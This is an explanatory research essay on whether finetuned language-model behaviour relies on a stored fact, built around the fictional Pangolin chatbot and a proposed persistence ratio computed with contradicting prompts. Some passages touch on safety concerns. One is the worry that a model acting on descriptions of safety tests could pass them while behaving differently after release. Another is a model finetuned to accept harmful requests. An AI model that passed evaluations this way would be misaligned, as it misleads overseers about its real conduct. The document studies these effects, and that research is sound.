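# Testing whether finetuned behaviour follows a stored fact by contradicting the fact in the prompt

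## How a fact learned in finetuning could change behaviour

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Finetuning continues this process on a much smaller body of text, chosen or written for a purpose. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a user can influence an answer only through the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

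A model's answer can draw on information from finetuning or from the prompt, and the two can conflict. An experimenter can therefore finetune a model on one version of a fact, put an incompatible version in the prompt, and observe which version the behaviour follows. The aim is to learn whether the model looks the fact up as it answers, or whether training on the fact changed the behaviour directly, so that no lookup is needed.

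The usual example is a fictional chatbot named Pangolin. Suppose the finetuning text consists of English sentences stating that Pangolin replies in German. The experimenter then writes a prompt in which Pangolin is asked about the weather, without mentioning German. The model continues with "Es ist sonnig," even though the finetuning text contained no German replies.

Finetuning a model on questions paired with German answers would predictably make it answer in German, since training makes a model continue text the way its training text continues. Such pairs are demonstrations, training examples that show the behaviour itself. "Pangolin replies in German" is a declarative fact, a statement about the world or about a model that implies a behaviour without showing it. The statement has become a stored fact if the finetuned model can reproduce it on request when the prompt doesn't supply it.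 These distinctions don't explain how an English sentence *about* German replies could make a model produce one.

A fact learned in finetuning could change behaviour through out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion from its training data although neither the premises nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" at once, without first writing down 1989, has presumably combined two separate facts inside its forward pass, the computation that produces the next token from the prompt. Evans acknowledges that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or had memorised the answer, and that in some cases part of the reasoning happens earlier, during training.

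### The chatbots of 2023

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented Pangolin and six other chatbots. They wanted to know whether a model could act on a description without an example to copy, because they were worried about safety testing. Pretraining text includes academic papers that describe how developers test models, and a model able to act on such a description could pass a test the first time it encountered it, regardless of how it behaved after release.

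Each chatbot had one task. For example, Albatross answered incorrectly, Raccoon gave the antonym of an adjective, Aardvark gave a country's international calling code, and Quokka responded to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers finetuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, then asked the models 100 questions per chatbot, naming the chatbot in each prompt. The score was the average accuracy over the seven tasks.

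Their first attempt failed. They finetuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on 300 copies of each description, for up to five passes through the data. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

The experiment worked only after the descriptions were paraphrased. Berglund and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each description to produce 300 versions ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin" is one), and they checked by hand that no version contained an example of the task. Accuracy rose to 17%. It rose to 37% when they also added demonstrations for three further chatbots, which they left out of the scoring. They thought the model could learn from these three chatbots that descriptions predict behaviour, and apply this to the rest. Demonstrations without paraphrases had no measurable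 effect.

Results varied widely between tasks. In the 37% condition, the largest GPT-3 model produced Quokka's fixed sentence essentially every time and got about 70% of the antonyms and 60% of the calling codes right. It failed on some tasks, including the often-quoted Pangolin example, where it almost never replied in German.

These were all "one-hop" tests, in which the prompt contains the chatbot's name. For the "two-hop" version, the researchers added documents linking each chatbot to an alias, for example by saying that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. The prompt then used only the alias. No document mentioned Latent's assistant together with German, so a German reply required information from two separate documents. The best model averaged 9% on the two-hop version. Yet with one particular wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions,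 and Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning could explain this. They may well be right, but models failed the German task in the easier version with one wording and succeeded in the harder version with another, and results that depend this much on wording are weak evidence for claims about mechanism.

Two other findings bear more directly on how a fact acts on behaviour. Recalling a description turned out to be much easier than acting on it: even the smallest models learned to reproduce the descriptions in response to prompts unlike those in training, while their performance of the tasks lagged behind. Possessing a stored fact is therefore not enough to produce the behaviour. (It could still be necessary.)

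The other finding comes from an experiment with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more probable. The researchers asked a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, for film reviews in Pangolin's name, and gave up to one point for positive sentiment and ten points for German. After 500 training steps, a model previously finetuned on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88% of the time, while a model that had never received those descriptions never started replying in German. The first model also came to use somewhat more German under the names of other chatbots. Berglund and colleagues concluded that the descriptions had been crucial for finding the behaviour but played no further part once the reward had reinforced it. This is plausible but thinly supported, because the effect under other names was at least ten times weaker than the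 effect for Pangolin. Still, the experiment illustrates how a behaviour could start from a fact and later stop depending on it.

These numbers are out of date. Evans, a co-author of the 2023 work, now describes it as research on weaker models that is still useful for its designs and concepts. Later work has used the same chatbots with stronger models, but the results are still uneven.

### Descriptions against demonstrations

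In Berglund's experiments, nothing in the training data contradicted the descriptions. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) finetuned models on demonstrations and on declarative statements that conflicted with them, then measured how much the statements changed the models' behaviour compared with finetuning on the demonstrations alone.

Their first task concerned medical advice. In the demonstrations, a chat assistant answered questions about broken household objects with a reply beginning "Sure" and refused questions about ailing body parts with a reply beginning "Sorry". The researchers kept four body parts and four objects out of the demonstrations and wrote descriptions of them instead, 200 phrasings each way. The descriptions called for advice on half of each group and refusal on the other half. This tested what the model would do about, say, a sore elbow, when every demonstration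 about a body part was a refusal but the descriptions of elbows called for advice.

To measure the effect they used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes. The unit is the nat. If $M$ is the model trained on demonstrations and descriptions, $D$ the model trained on demonstrations alone, and $x$ the body part or object in the question, the effect is

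$$s_x\left(\log\frac{p_M(\text{advice}\mid x)}{p_M(\text{refusal}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_D(\text{advice}\mid x)}{p_D(\text{refusal}\mid x)}\right)$$

where $s_x$ is $+1$ if the descriptions of $x$ call for advice and $-1$ if they call for refusal. A positive value means that the descriptions pushed the model the way they should. In practice the researchers compared the scores of the two tokens "Sure" and "Sorry" directly after the prompt.

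Over 20 finetuning runs of Llama-2 7B Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the mean effect was 0.58 ± 0.36 nats (95% confidence interval). Meinke and Evans translate this as a rise from a 1% chance of giving advice to a 3% chance. An exact 1% would become about 1.8%, so the 3% seems to come from rounding. On either figure, the model still refused almost every time. The effect is statistically significant, but Meinke and Evans note that it would have little practical consequence.

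The second task had larger effects and better controls. Models were given a country and wrote short profiles of teachers from it. In half of the runs, 80% of the European teachers in the demonstrations were male and 80% of the African teachers were female, and the other runs reversed this. Descriptions then stated that nearly all teachers in a country absent from the demonstrations were of one sex. The descriptions shifted the log-odds by 0.52 nats for the largest GPT-3 model and by 1.46 for Llama-2 7B. Starting from a 20% chance, these shifts would lead to about 30% and 52%, whereas a model that simply followed the descriptions should reach roughly 90%.

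A sceptic could say that "Female" becomes more probable when "Italy" is in the prompt only because the word "female" occurs near "Italy" in the descriptions, which would require no understanding of the sentence. Meinke and Evans had partly guarded against this by phrasing about half of the descriptions negatively ("scarcely any male teachers"). They then changed the task in four ways, each of which removes some of the overlap in wording.

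| Version of the teacher task | GPT-3 175B (nats) | Llama-2 7B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Prompt names the capital city instead of the country | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Descriptions name only large cities, prompt names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Descriptions use "men" and "women", never "male" or "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Profile gives the teacher's name before the sex | not run | 0.87 |

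Every effect in the table is smaller than the original but still positive. The last row is perhaps the most informative, because there the model has to generate a name such as Maria or Juan before it reaches the word "Male" or "Female". In a related task about weather reports, however, where sunshine alternated between even and odd years, descriptions had no detectable effect.

The checks rule out literal word matching, but I would not say they rule out looser association, since Rome and Italy, or "women" and "female", lie close together in any language model. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) describe this possibility in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They finetuned GPT-4o, a much stronger model, on descriptions of Pangolin and two other chatbots, showed it some German replies as though it had written them, and asked for its name. It answered Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49%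 when it was shown no replies. One explanation they offer is that the model silently reasons in steps, from the replies to the description "replies in German" and then to the name. The other is that finetuning pushed the name and the description so close together inside the model that activating one activates the other. They point out that only reasoning in steps would allow a model to say which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, but they did not test this. The result also held for only one of the three chatbots, and not at all for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

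Text about behaviour can have a larger effect than the small effects of 2023 suggest. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied how much discussion of AI behaviour went into the pretraining of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Extra synthetic documents about well-aligned AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and a smaller difference remained after later training. This was far more text than a few hundred sentences, and the models saw it at an earlier stage. Documents about AI conduct can also easily show examples of the conduct as well as describe it, so the result is evidence that such text matters, but less clearly evidence about declarative facts.

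### Three explanations for one German reply

Meinke and Evans end their introduction by naming two possible mechanisms. The model might retrieve the memorised statements and reason from them while it answers, or it might derive conclusions during finetuning and retrieve those conclusions later. They leave telling the two apart to future work. In both cases the model retrieves something. A third possibility is that it retrieves nothing, and this is the most important rival explanation for the Pangolin case.

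#### Inference-time retrieval

On this explanation, the model recalls the stored fact during inference, which means while the trained model is being run. The word "Pangolin" in the prompt triggers the recall. Somewhere in the middle of the forward pass, the model's internal state comes to represent "replies in German", and later stages of the computation raise the probability of German words. The fact has the same effect as it would if somebody had typed it into the prompt, so removing or replacing it should stop the German replies.

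This requires a model to recall something and put it to use without writing anything down, and models are uneven at that. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about invented people until they answered single-fact questions with 97% accuracy. The models still failed at questions that joined two facts, such as the birth date of somebody's closest friend, unless pretraining had already shown the people concerned in contexts that combined facts about them. Current large models do better with real-world facts. *ImplicitHop*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that they joined two remembered facts correctly 37–64% of the time, though they knew every fact involved, and at least 94% of the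 time when the facts stood in the prompt. Retrieval during the forward pass thus looks possible and unreliable. It would be rash to assume it whenever a finetuned model behaves as a fact implies, and just as rash to rule it out. (Replying in German because of one remembered sentence is also a different job from chaining two facts about people, so the percentages carry over only loosely.)

#### Direct reshaping

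Here finetuning on the fact changes the tendency to reply in German, and the model can show this tendency without recalling the fact. This can happen even though the training text contains no German replies to imitate, because a weight rarely serves only one purpose. When the algorithm makes "German" more probable after "Pangolin replies in", it adjusts weights that may also help to produce German text. If the model uses some of the same weights to represent German as a topic and to write in German, then learning the sentence will also make German replies more likely. Researchers can measure whether the weight adjustments for a description and for the behaviour point in the same direction.

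Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In several well-known cases, finetuning had essentially added one constant vector to the model's internal activity, which pushed it towards a general concept such as risk or caution. This makes direct reshaping plausible for Pangolin but doesn't establish it, because their models learned from examples of choices rather than statements about a chatbot.

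#### A derived conclusion

A model might also draw a consequence from the fact during training and store the consequence. Suppose the finetuning documents say that Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin replies in German. During training, the model might infer and store that Latent's assistant replies in German, which no document said. Asked later as Latent's assistant, the model recalls this conclusion and replies in German. As in inference-time retrieval, the model recalls something stored, but it recalls the conclusion directly and no longer uses the premise about Pangolin to reach it.

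The explanation is least distinctive when there is only one fact. If that fact is "Pangolin replies in German" and the prompt names Pangolin, anything the model might derive from it is almost the same as the fact itself. With two or more facts, there is a real difference between them and what the model might derive.

#### Why an ordinary prompt cannot separate them

Under all three explanations, Pangolin answers the question about the weather with "Es ist sonnig." Asking more questions of the same kind gives stronger evidence that the model replies in German, but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

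The obvious supplementary checks do not help much either. A correct answer to the question of what language Pangolin uses shows that the model has stored the fact, but training could also have reshaped the model's tendency to speak German, with the fact playing no part when it talks about the weather. Finding that the German appears only under Pangolin's name would exclude a crude general drift towards German but not reshaping, since training can tie a tendency to a name. Wang and colleagues even found that a vector added in every case could produce a behaviour that appeared only with a trigger. The need for paraphrases is equally ambiguous. Three hundred wordings may make a fact easier to retrieve from unfamiliar prompts, or they may spread the adjustments over more of the parts of the model that produce German. Synthetic document finetuning, which takes the idea further by training on many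 generated documents written as though a chosen fact were true, is ambiguous in the same way.

In the two-hop results, a German reply from "Latent's assistant" suggests that the model connected two documents. The model could have made the connection during training or while answering.

### Contradicting the fact

None of these checks changes the fact itself. The explanations differ on what the behaviour depends on, and a natural way to test whether it depends on the fact is to change the fact and see whether the behaviour changes. Editing a fact in the weights without affecting anything else is difficult, so it is easier to state a different fact in the prompt.

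The experimenter gives the model finetuned on "Pangolin replies in German" a contradicting prompt, which contains a version of the fact incompatible with the one used in finetuning. The prompt might state that Pangolin replies in French, then include the same English question about the weather. In the conflict Meinke and Evans set up, both versions were in the training data and had affected the weights before the model was asked a question. Here only the finetuned version has done so, and the conflicting version appears in the prompt.

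A reply in French suggests that the model looks up a statement about Pangolin and uses the one in the prompt, where it would otherwise have used the one stored in finetuning. A reply in German has at least two possible explanations. Finetuning may have changed the behaviour directly, so that changing the statement has no effect. Alternatively, the model may have stored its derived conclusion about Latent's assistant as a separate fact. A prompt that contradicts only the sentence about Pangolin may leave that fact untouched, and the model would then still reply in German by looking it up.

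## What each explanation predicts, and how to score the result

Each of the three explanations predicts how Pangolin will reply when the prompt states that Pangolin replies in French, but only when combined with an assumption about what a model does with a statement in its prompt. Most of the difficulty in scoring the test comes from these assumptions.

### Predictions for a prompt about French

Inference-time retrieval predicts a French reply, assuming the model uses the statement in the prompt instead of the remembered one. The same assumption also implies the stricter prediction that the finetuned model and the original model should be equally likely to reply in German. Both would then be relying only on the statement in the prompt, because the original model knows nothing about Pangolin.

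Direct reshaping predicts that, after the French sentence is added, the finetuned model stays more inclined towards German than the original model, by about the same margin as before. It doesn't predict which language the finetuned model will reply in, because the French sentence makes any model that can follow a description more likely to reply in French, even one that isn't using the stored fact. Finetuning has the opposite effect, and the language of the reply depends on which effect is stronger.

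Whether the margin stays the same depends on what finetuning changed. Wang and colleagues give one reason to expect that it does. They examined the vector that finetuning added inside Google's Gemma 3 12B while the model processed a training example and while it processed an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the tasks they compared, the vectors almost always lay along the same line. If the change depends so little on the text, it should also be present when the text mentions French. But they compared only the vectors' directions, so the size could still vary with the prompt.

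For a single fact, the derived-conclusion and retrieval explanations make the same prediction, because in both cases the prompt contradicts what the model has stored. Their predictions differ when the question is addressed to Latent's assistant. If the model has stored a conclusion about that assistant, it should switch to French only if the prompt contradicts that conclusion directly, by stating that Latent's assistant replies in French.

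### Why the language of the reply settles little

Prompts can override trained habits, so a French reply isn't good evidence for retrieval. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to accept harmful requests, which raised acceptance from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) telling the model to refuse such requests, acceptance fell to 26.2%. They had trained this habit directly, so the instruction had no stored fact about the model to replace, yet it removed about three quarters of the behaviour.

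Something similar happens to habits that developers never intended. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looked for unwanted habits that Claude models had picked up in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. With Anthropic's published system prompts in place, the habits became much rarer and harder to reproduce, though some survived. The paper suggests one possible explanation, which is that those prompts may counteract the habits by describing the intended behaviour in detail.

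A German reply is no easier to interpret. It could come from a habit that the prompt failed to override, or from a model that retrieves the German fact and gives it more weight than the sentence in the prompt. Habits that resist prompting do exist. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes how post-training makes models articulate, knowledgeable and accommodating, and how these tendencies resist instructions to behave otherwise.

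Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide some evidence that stored facts can be this robust. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents, each copy on a different false fact. In a test conversation, the user asked whether the model was sure of its answer and then claimed that authoritative sources contradicted it. The finetuned models kept asserting the false fact more often than models given it only in the prompt. Pushback from a user isn't quite the same as a rival fact stated in the prompt, but a model that resists the pushback may also resist the rival fact.

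The order in which a model sees information can also determine whether it follows the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding that models follow a conflicting document when they see only that document, but resist it when they have first seen evidence for the answer they learned in training. Asking "What language does Pangolin use?" at the start of the conversation, to check that the fact is stored, could therefore change the result of the test that follows.

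### Comparing four cells

The language of one reply mixes the effect of finetuning with the effect of the prompt. Separating them takes two more ingredients: the original model, and a neutral prompt that names Pangolin without mentioning its language. Two models and two prompts make four cells, and in each cell the experimenter measures

$$L=\log\frac{p(\text{reply in German})}{p(\text{reply in French})}$$

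$L$ is the log-odds of German over French. At $L=0$ the two languages are equally likely. At $L=4.5$ German is 90 times as likely as French, and at $L=-4.5$ French is 90 times as likely as German.

The persistence ratio is the share of finetuning's effect on $L$ that remains under the contradicting prompt:

$$\text{persistence ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{finetuned, contradicted}}-L_{\text{original, contradicted}}}{L_{\text{finetuned, neutral}}-L_{\text{original, neutral}}}$$

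It is a new measure made for this test, without a track record, so it's worth seeing exactly what it responds to. Let $f$ be the effect of finetuning under the neutral prompt (the denominator), and let $c$ be the effect of the contradicting prompt on the original model. If the two effects simply added up, the fourth cell would follow from the other three. Let $i$ be the amount by which it differs from that sum:

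$$L_{\text{finetuned, contradicted}}=L_{\text{original, neutral}}+f+c+i$$

Substituting this into the definition gives

$$\text{persistence ratio}=\frac{f+i}{f}=1+\frac{i}{f}$$

The ratio doesn't depend on $c$, the prompt's own strength. A more forceful French sentence produces more French replies, but it doesn't lower the ratio unless it also shrinks the gap between the two models. If the effects of finetuning and the prompt add, the statistical interaction $i$ is zero and the ratio is 1. If the prompt cancels finetuning's effect entirely, $i=-f$ and the ratio is 0.

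The denominator corresponds to the log-odds measure that Meinke and Evans call the direction-adjusted effect, except that their baseline was the model trained on demonstrations alone. They never put a contradicting statement in the prompt, so their effect shows that the descriptions changed behaviour but not whether the model recalled them. Measuring the effect again with a contradicting prompt, against the same baseline model, would give the numerator. The sign they use for the direction of the descriptions cancels in the ratio for any one fact, but it is needed when averaging over facts, because otherwise the effects in models trained towards French would cancel out those in models trained towards German.

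Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, made the same kind of comparison using documents. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger one supervises them. The model answered questions about scientific papers. For each question, the researchers also edited one fact in the paper so that a different answer was correct.

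Training raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% and lowered it on the edited papers from 44.5% to 39.2%. The interaction is the second change minus the first, −5.3 − 3.4 = −8.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.4 to −5.1). Testing only the original papers would have shown the improvement but missed the drop. Among questions a model had answered correctly from the original paper, the share on which it kept the old answer after the edit rose from 20.1% to 35.8%.

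The increase was also larger on questions where the model had more strongly favoured the old answer before training. It was about 20 points in the quarter of questions with the strongest prior preference and about 5 points in the quarter with the weakest. Xu and colleagues do not infer an internal mechanism from these associations. The persistence ratio also describes behaviour, so the same caution applies to it.

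### Three invented cases

The numbers below are invented. In all three cases, the original model is equally likely to reply in German or French under the neutral prompt, and finetuning raises $L$ to 4.5. The last column counts only replies in German or French.

| Case | Original, neutral | Finetuned, neutral | Original, contradicted | Finetuned, contradicted | Persistence ratio | Finetuned model's French replies under contradiction |
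|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 | −4.0 | 0.11 | 98.2% |
| B | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 4.5 | −9 | −4.5 | 1 | 98.9% |

In case A, the French sentence reduces the effect of finetuning from 4.5 nats to 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5/4.5, or 0.11. Inference-time retrieval predicts this pattern if the model uses the statement in the prompt instead of the remembered one.

In case B, the sentence lowers $L$ by 4.5 in both models, so the finetuned model's $L$ remains 4.5 higher than the other model's. The sentence cancels the effect of finetuning, and the finetuned model replies in each language half the time. Direct reshaping predicts this result if finetuning added a fixed amount to the log-odds.

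Case C differs from B only in having a more effective French sentence, which lowers $L$ by 9. Finetuning still has its full effect, but the prompt now outweighs it, and the finetuned model replies in French 98.9% of the time. That is slightly more often than in case A, where finetuning's effect has nearly disappeared. An experimenter who only read the replies would conclude that the models in both A and C had looked the fact up.

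Working with probabilities instead of log-odds would lead to the same mistake. Under the neutral prompt, finetuning raises the probability of German from 50% to 98.9%, a gain of 49 percentage points. Under the contradicting prompt in case C, it raises the probability from 0.012% to 1.1%, a gain of about one point. On this scale, only 2% of the effect remains in case C, and 1% in case A. Yet in case C, finetuning multiplies the odds of German by 90 under either prompt. The gain in percentage points is small under the contradicting prompt because the probability starts so close to zero.

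### What contradicting the premise adds

With a single fact, retrieval and a derived conclusion both predict a ratio of 0. With two facts, the experimenter can contradict either the premise about Pangolin or the conclusion about Latent's assistant, and the explanations then make different predictions. The predictions below assume that a statement in the prompt replaces a remembered statement about the same thing, and that a reshaped tendency adds a fixed amount to $L$.

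| Explanation | Question to Pangolin; prompt has Pangolin replying in French | Question to Latent's assistant; prompt has Pangolin replying in French | Question to Latent's assistant; prompt has Latent's assistant replying in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time retrieval | 0 | below 0 | 0 |
| Derived conclusion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct reshaping | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The negative entry is perhaps the most useful. The original model hasn't learned that Latent makes Pangolin, so a sentence about Pangolin should have little effect on its replies as Latent's assistant, though the word "French" might lower its $L$ to −1. If the finetuned model works out its language while answering, it can combine the link it has learned with the French sentence, and its $L$ might fall to −4.5. These numbers, also invented, give a ratio of (−4.5 + 1)/4.5, or −0.78, which would mean that finetuning on text about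 German had made French replies *more* likely here.

A fixed pull towards German could hardly produce that result, and neither could a stored conclusion about German. The result would show that the behaviour of Latent's assistant depended on what the model treated as true of Pangolin at the time. It wouldn't show how the model used the link between Latent and Pangolin, since finetuning might simply have brought the two names close together inside the model.

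This test requires the model to combine a remembered fact with one in the prompt. That is probably easier than combining two remembered facts, which the model must already do to reply in German under the neutral prompt if the retrieval explanation is right. However, two-hop effects have often been small, as in Berglund's experiments, and a ratio computed from a small effect is unreliable.

### When the ratio misleads

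These predictions all assume that a prompt replaces a recalled fact and adds to a trained tendency. Either assumption could be wrong.

The case for adding is the better supported. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They pushed the answers towards a persona, such as a narcissist's, in two ways. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, and they added a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. If $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ the strength of the vector, the log-odds of the persona's answer followed

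$$\log o = a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. The formula has one term for the vector and one for the examples, and no term in which they interact. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

If finetuning on the Pangolin sentence works like adding a steering vector, its effect and the prompt's should add, giving a ratio of 1. Bigelow and colleagues' results support this only indirectly, because they added vectors by hand and used example answers in the prompt, while the Pangolin test uses finetuning and a single statement. The vector's effect was also close to linear only at moderate strengths and tapered off beyond them, so a strong trained tendency and a strong contradicting prompt might fall outside the range in which effects add.

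A recalled fact may also add to the prompt's effect instead of being replaced by it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied how models recall well-known facts and found several separate mechanisms, none sufficient by itself, whose contributions sum to the right answer. Suppose a model recalls "German" from its weights and reads "French" in its prompt, and each adds its own amount to the scores of the possible next words. The stored fact would then contribute 4.5 nats with or without the French sentence, so the ratio would be 1, as under direct reshaping, even though the model had recalled the fact for every question. A ratio near 1 is therefore evidence against retrieval in which the prompt replaces the memory, but not against retrieval in which the two add. Only experiments on the model's internals can show how prompt and memory combine.

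A ratio near 0 has the opposite weakness, because some prompts suppress a trained tendency without replacing any fact. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence about a coin, asked for predictions, then added sixteen new tosses and measured how much of the earlier evidence's influence remained. Their measure, "retention", is the most similar published measure to the persistence ratio. In one condition, they used a steering vector to give a model the prediction that a different record of tosses would have produced. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses undid the vector's effect, even though no text or remembered fact was behind the prediction. A passage of similar length about a town library left the effect in place.

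A finetuned tendency may be harder to override than this, since it is stored in the weights. But in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) also switched off finetuned behaviour from the prompt. They optimised a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to any words, to move the model back towards its original behaviour. This worked better on models they had trained to carry the behaviour in a limited set of components than on ordinary finetuned models. No experimenter would write such a prompt by accident, so the result shows only that a low ratio is possible without retrieval. The refusal instruction in Zhao and colleagues' experiment is more worrying because it was in plain English.

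The form of a prompt can also interfere with recall. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested small Pythia models on facts they had learned as statements and could recall when completing a sentence. When the prompt had the form of a list, the 410-million-parameter models recalled none of those facts, and the 1.4-billion-parameter models recalled only 4%. If the contradicting prompt is a formatted profile of Pangolin and the neutral prompt is a plain question, the ratio could fall because the model has trouble recalling any fact when prompted with a profile. The neutral prompt should therefore match the contradicting one in length and form, with a sentence such as "Pangolin replies within seconds" replacing the one about French.

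The contradicting prompt might also weaken all of the model's preferences, not just those that depend on the Pangolin fact. If it halved every preference between languages, the gap between the finetuned and original models would halve too, and the persistence ratio would be 0.5 even though the prompt had no specific effect on the Pangolin fact. Li and colleagues avoid this problem with a second measure, which divides the surviving influence of the old evidence by the influence of the new tosses, so anything that shrinks both by the same factor cancels. Such shrinkage doesn't cancel in the persistence ratio, because its numerator and denominator come from different prompts. An experimenter can at least check whether the contradicting prompt also shrinks a trained preference that it doesn't contradict.

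A ratio of 1 means that the prompt moved both models equally, so a ratio well above 1 means that finetuning also made the model less responsive to the prompt. Suppose the finetuned model follows the stored German fact and ignores the prompt, so that its $L$ stays at 4.5 while the French sentence lowers the original model's $L$ to −4.5. The gap between the models grows from 4.5 to 9, and the ratio is 2. In such cases, finetuning may have given the model a fact that outweighs the prompt, or it may have made the model worse at using prompts in general, as distillation seems to have done to the model that read scientific papers.

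### Measuring the log-odds

The most direct way to obtain $L$ is to read the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies. This requires the model's weights or a service that reports token probabilities. Meinke and Evans could compare the scores of "Sure" and "Sorry" because their training examples always began with one or the other. German and French replies can begin in many ways, and some openings, such as the name Pangolin, belong to neither language. An experimenter could instead fix two complete replies, "Es ist sonnig." and "Il y a du soleil.", and compare their probabilities in every cell. One reply may be more probable because it is shorter or more natural, but if this advantage is the same for both models, it cancels when one model's $L$ is subtracted from the other's.

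$L$ also leaves out English, the language most models would use to answer an English question. Finetuning could raise $L$ from 0 to 4.5 while the model still replies in English 99% of the time, in German 0.99% and in French 0.01%. $L$ would then measure a preference that almost never shows in the model's replies. Li and colleagues interpreted a measurement only if the answers they were comparing made up at least 30% of the total probability. The Pangolin test would also benefit from a similar threshold, chosen in advance, and from reporting how often each model replies in English.

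Token probabilities are a better measure than counts of sampled replies, because the interesting cells often lie close to 0% or 100%. In case C, the original model under the contradicting prompt replies in German about once in 8,100 times. A thousand samples would most likely contain no German, and the log-odds of zero are undefined. Meinke and Evans had the same problem when Llama-2 7B wrote a thousand teacher profiles for some countries and made every teacher the same sex, so they capped the probabilities at 99.9%. Applying that cap to case C would raise the original model's log-odds from −9 to −6.9 and lower the ratio from 1 to 0.53, even though the effect is intact.

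The persistence ratio is unreliable when acceptance rates are 0% or 100%, as they are in Zhao and colleagues' results. The original model accepted 0% of harmful requests under both prompts. The finetuned model accepted 100% with no system prompt and 26.2% under the refusal instruction. Three of the four cells therefore have no finite log-odds. Replacing 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% gives a persistence ratio of 0.39. Using 0.1% and 99.9% gives 0.43, and using 0.01% and 99.99% gives 0.44. As the replacement values approach 0% and 100%, the ratio approaches one half whatever the true probabilities were, because the numerator contains one replaced cell and the denominator contains two. The results support only the conclusion that the instruction weakened the habit without eliminating it.

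The ratio is unreliable when finetuning has had little effect, because that effect is the denominator. The descriptions in Meinke and Evans's medical task had an effect of 0.58 ± 0.36 nats, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.22 to 0.94. If a contradicting prompt reduced the effect to exactly 0.29, the best estimate of the ratio would be 0.5, but the uncertainty in the denominator alone would allow anything from 0.31 to 1.32, which covers most of the range between the competing explanations' predictions. In their task with even and odd years, where the effect was −0.01 ± 0.22, the ratio would be meaningless.

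It helps to average $L$ over many questions and several finetuning runs before dividing, because a few questions with tiny denominators can dominate an average of ratios. The experimenter should also report all four values of $L$ beside the ratio, so that readers can tell whether a model lost a large effect or had only a small one to begin with.

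## Building the test: training data, contradicting prompts and comparison models

A persistence ratio is worth computing only if finetuning taught the model the fact and changed its behaviour without showing it any German. The experimenter therefore has to get the training text right before writing a contradicting prompt.

### Training on statements alone

The text should state in many ways that Pangolin replies in German, but it should never contain a German reply. Imran and colleagues wrote five questions and answers about each of their chatbots by hand, expanded them to 300, and read the results to check that none contained an example of the behaviour. For a language habit, software can do most of this checking by discarding any document that contains a German sentence. Long synthetic documents need the check more than one-line paraphrases do, because a language model asked to write a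 news article about Pangolin may well invent a sample conversation.

The format can also teach the model something unintended. If the descriptions are written as a user asking about Pangolin and an assistant answering in English, every example also demonstrates replying in English. Plain documents avoid this problem. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats while teaching models false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Conversations worked as well as documents only when the model was trained on the user's turns as well as the assistant's.

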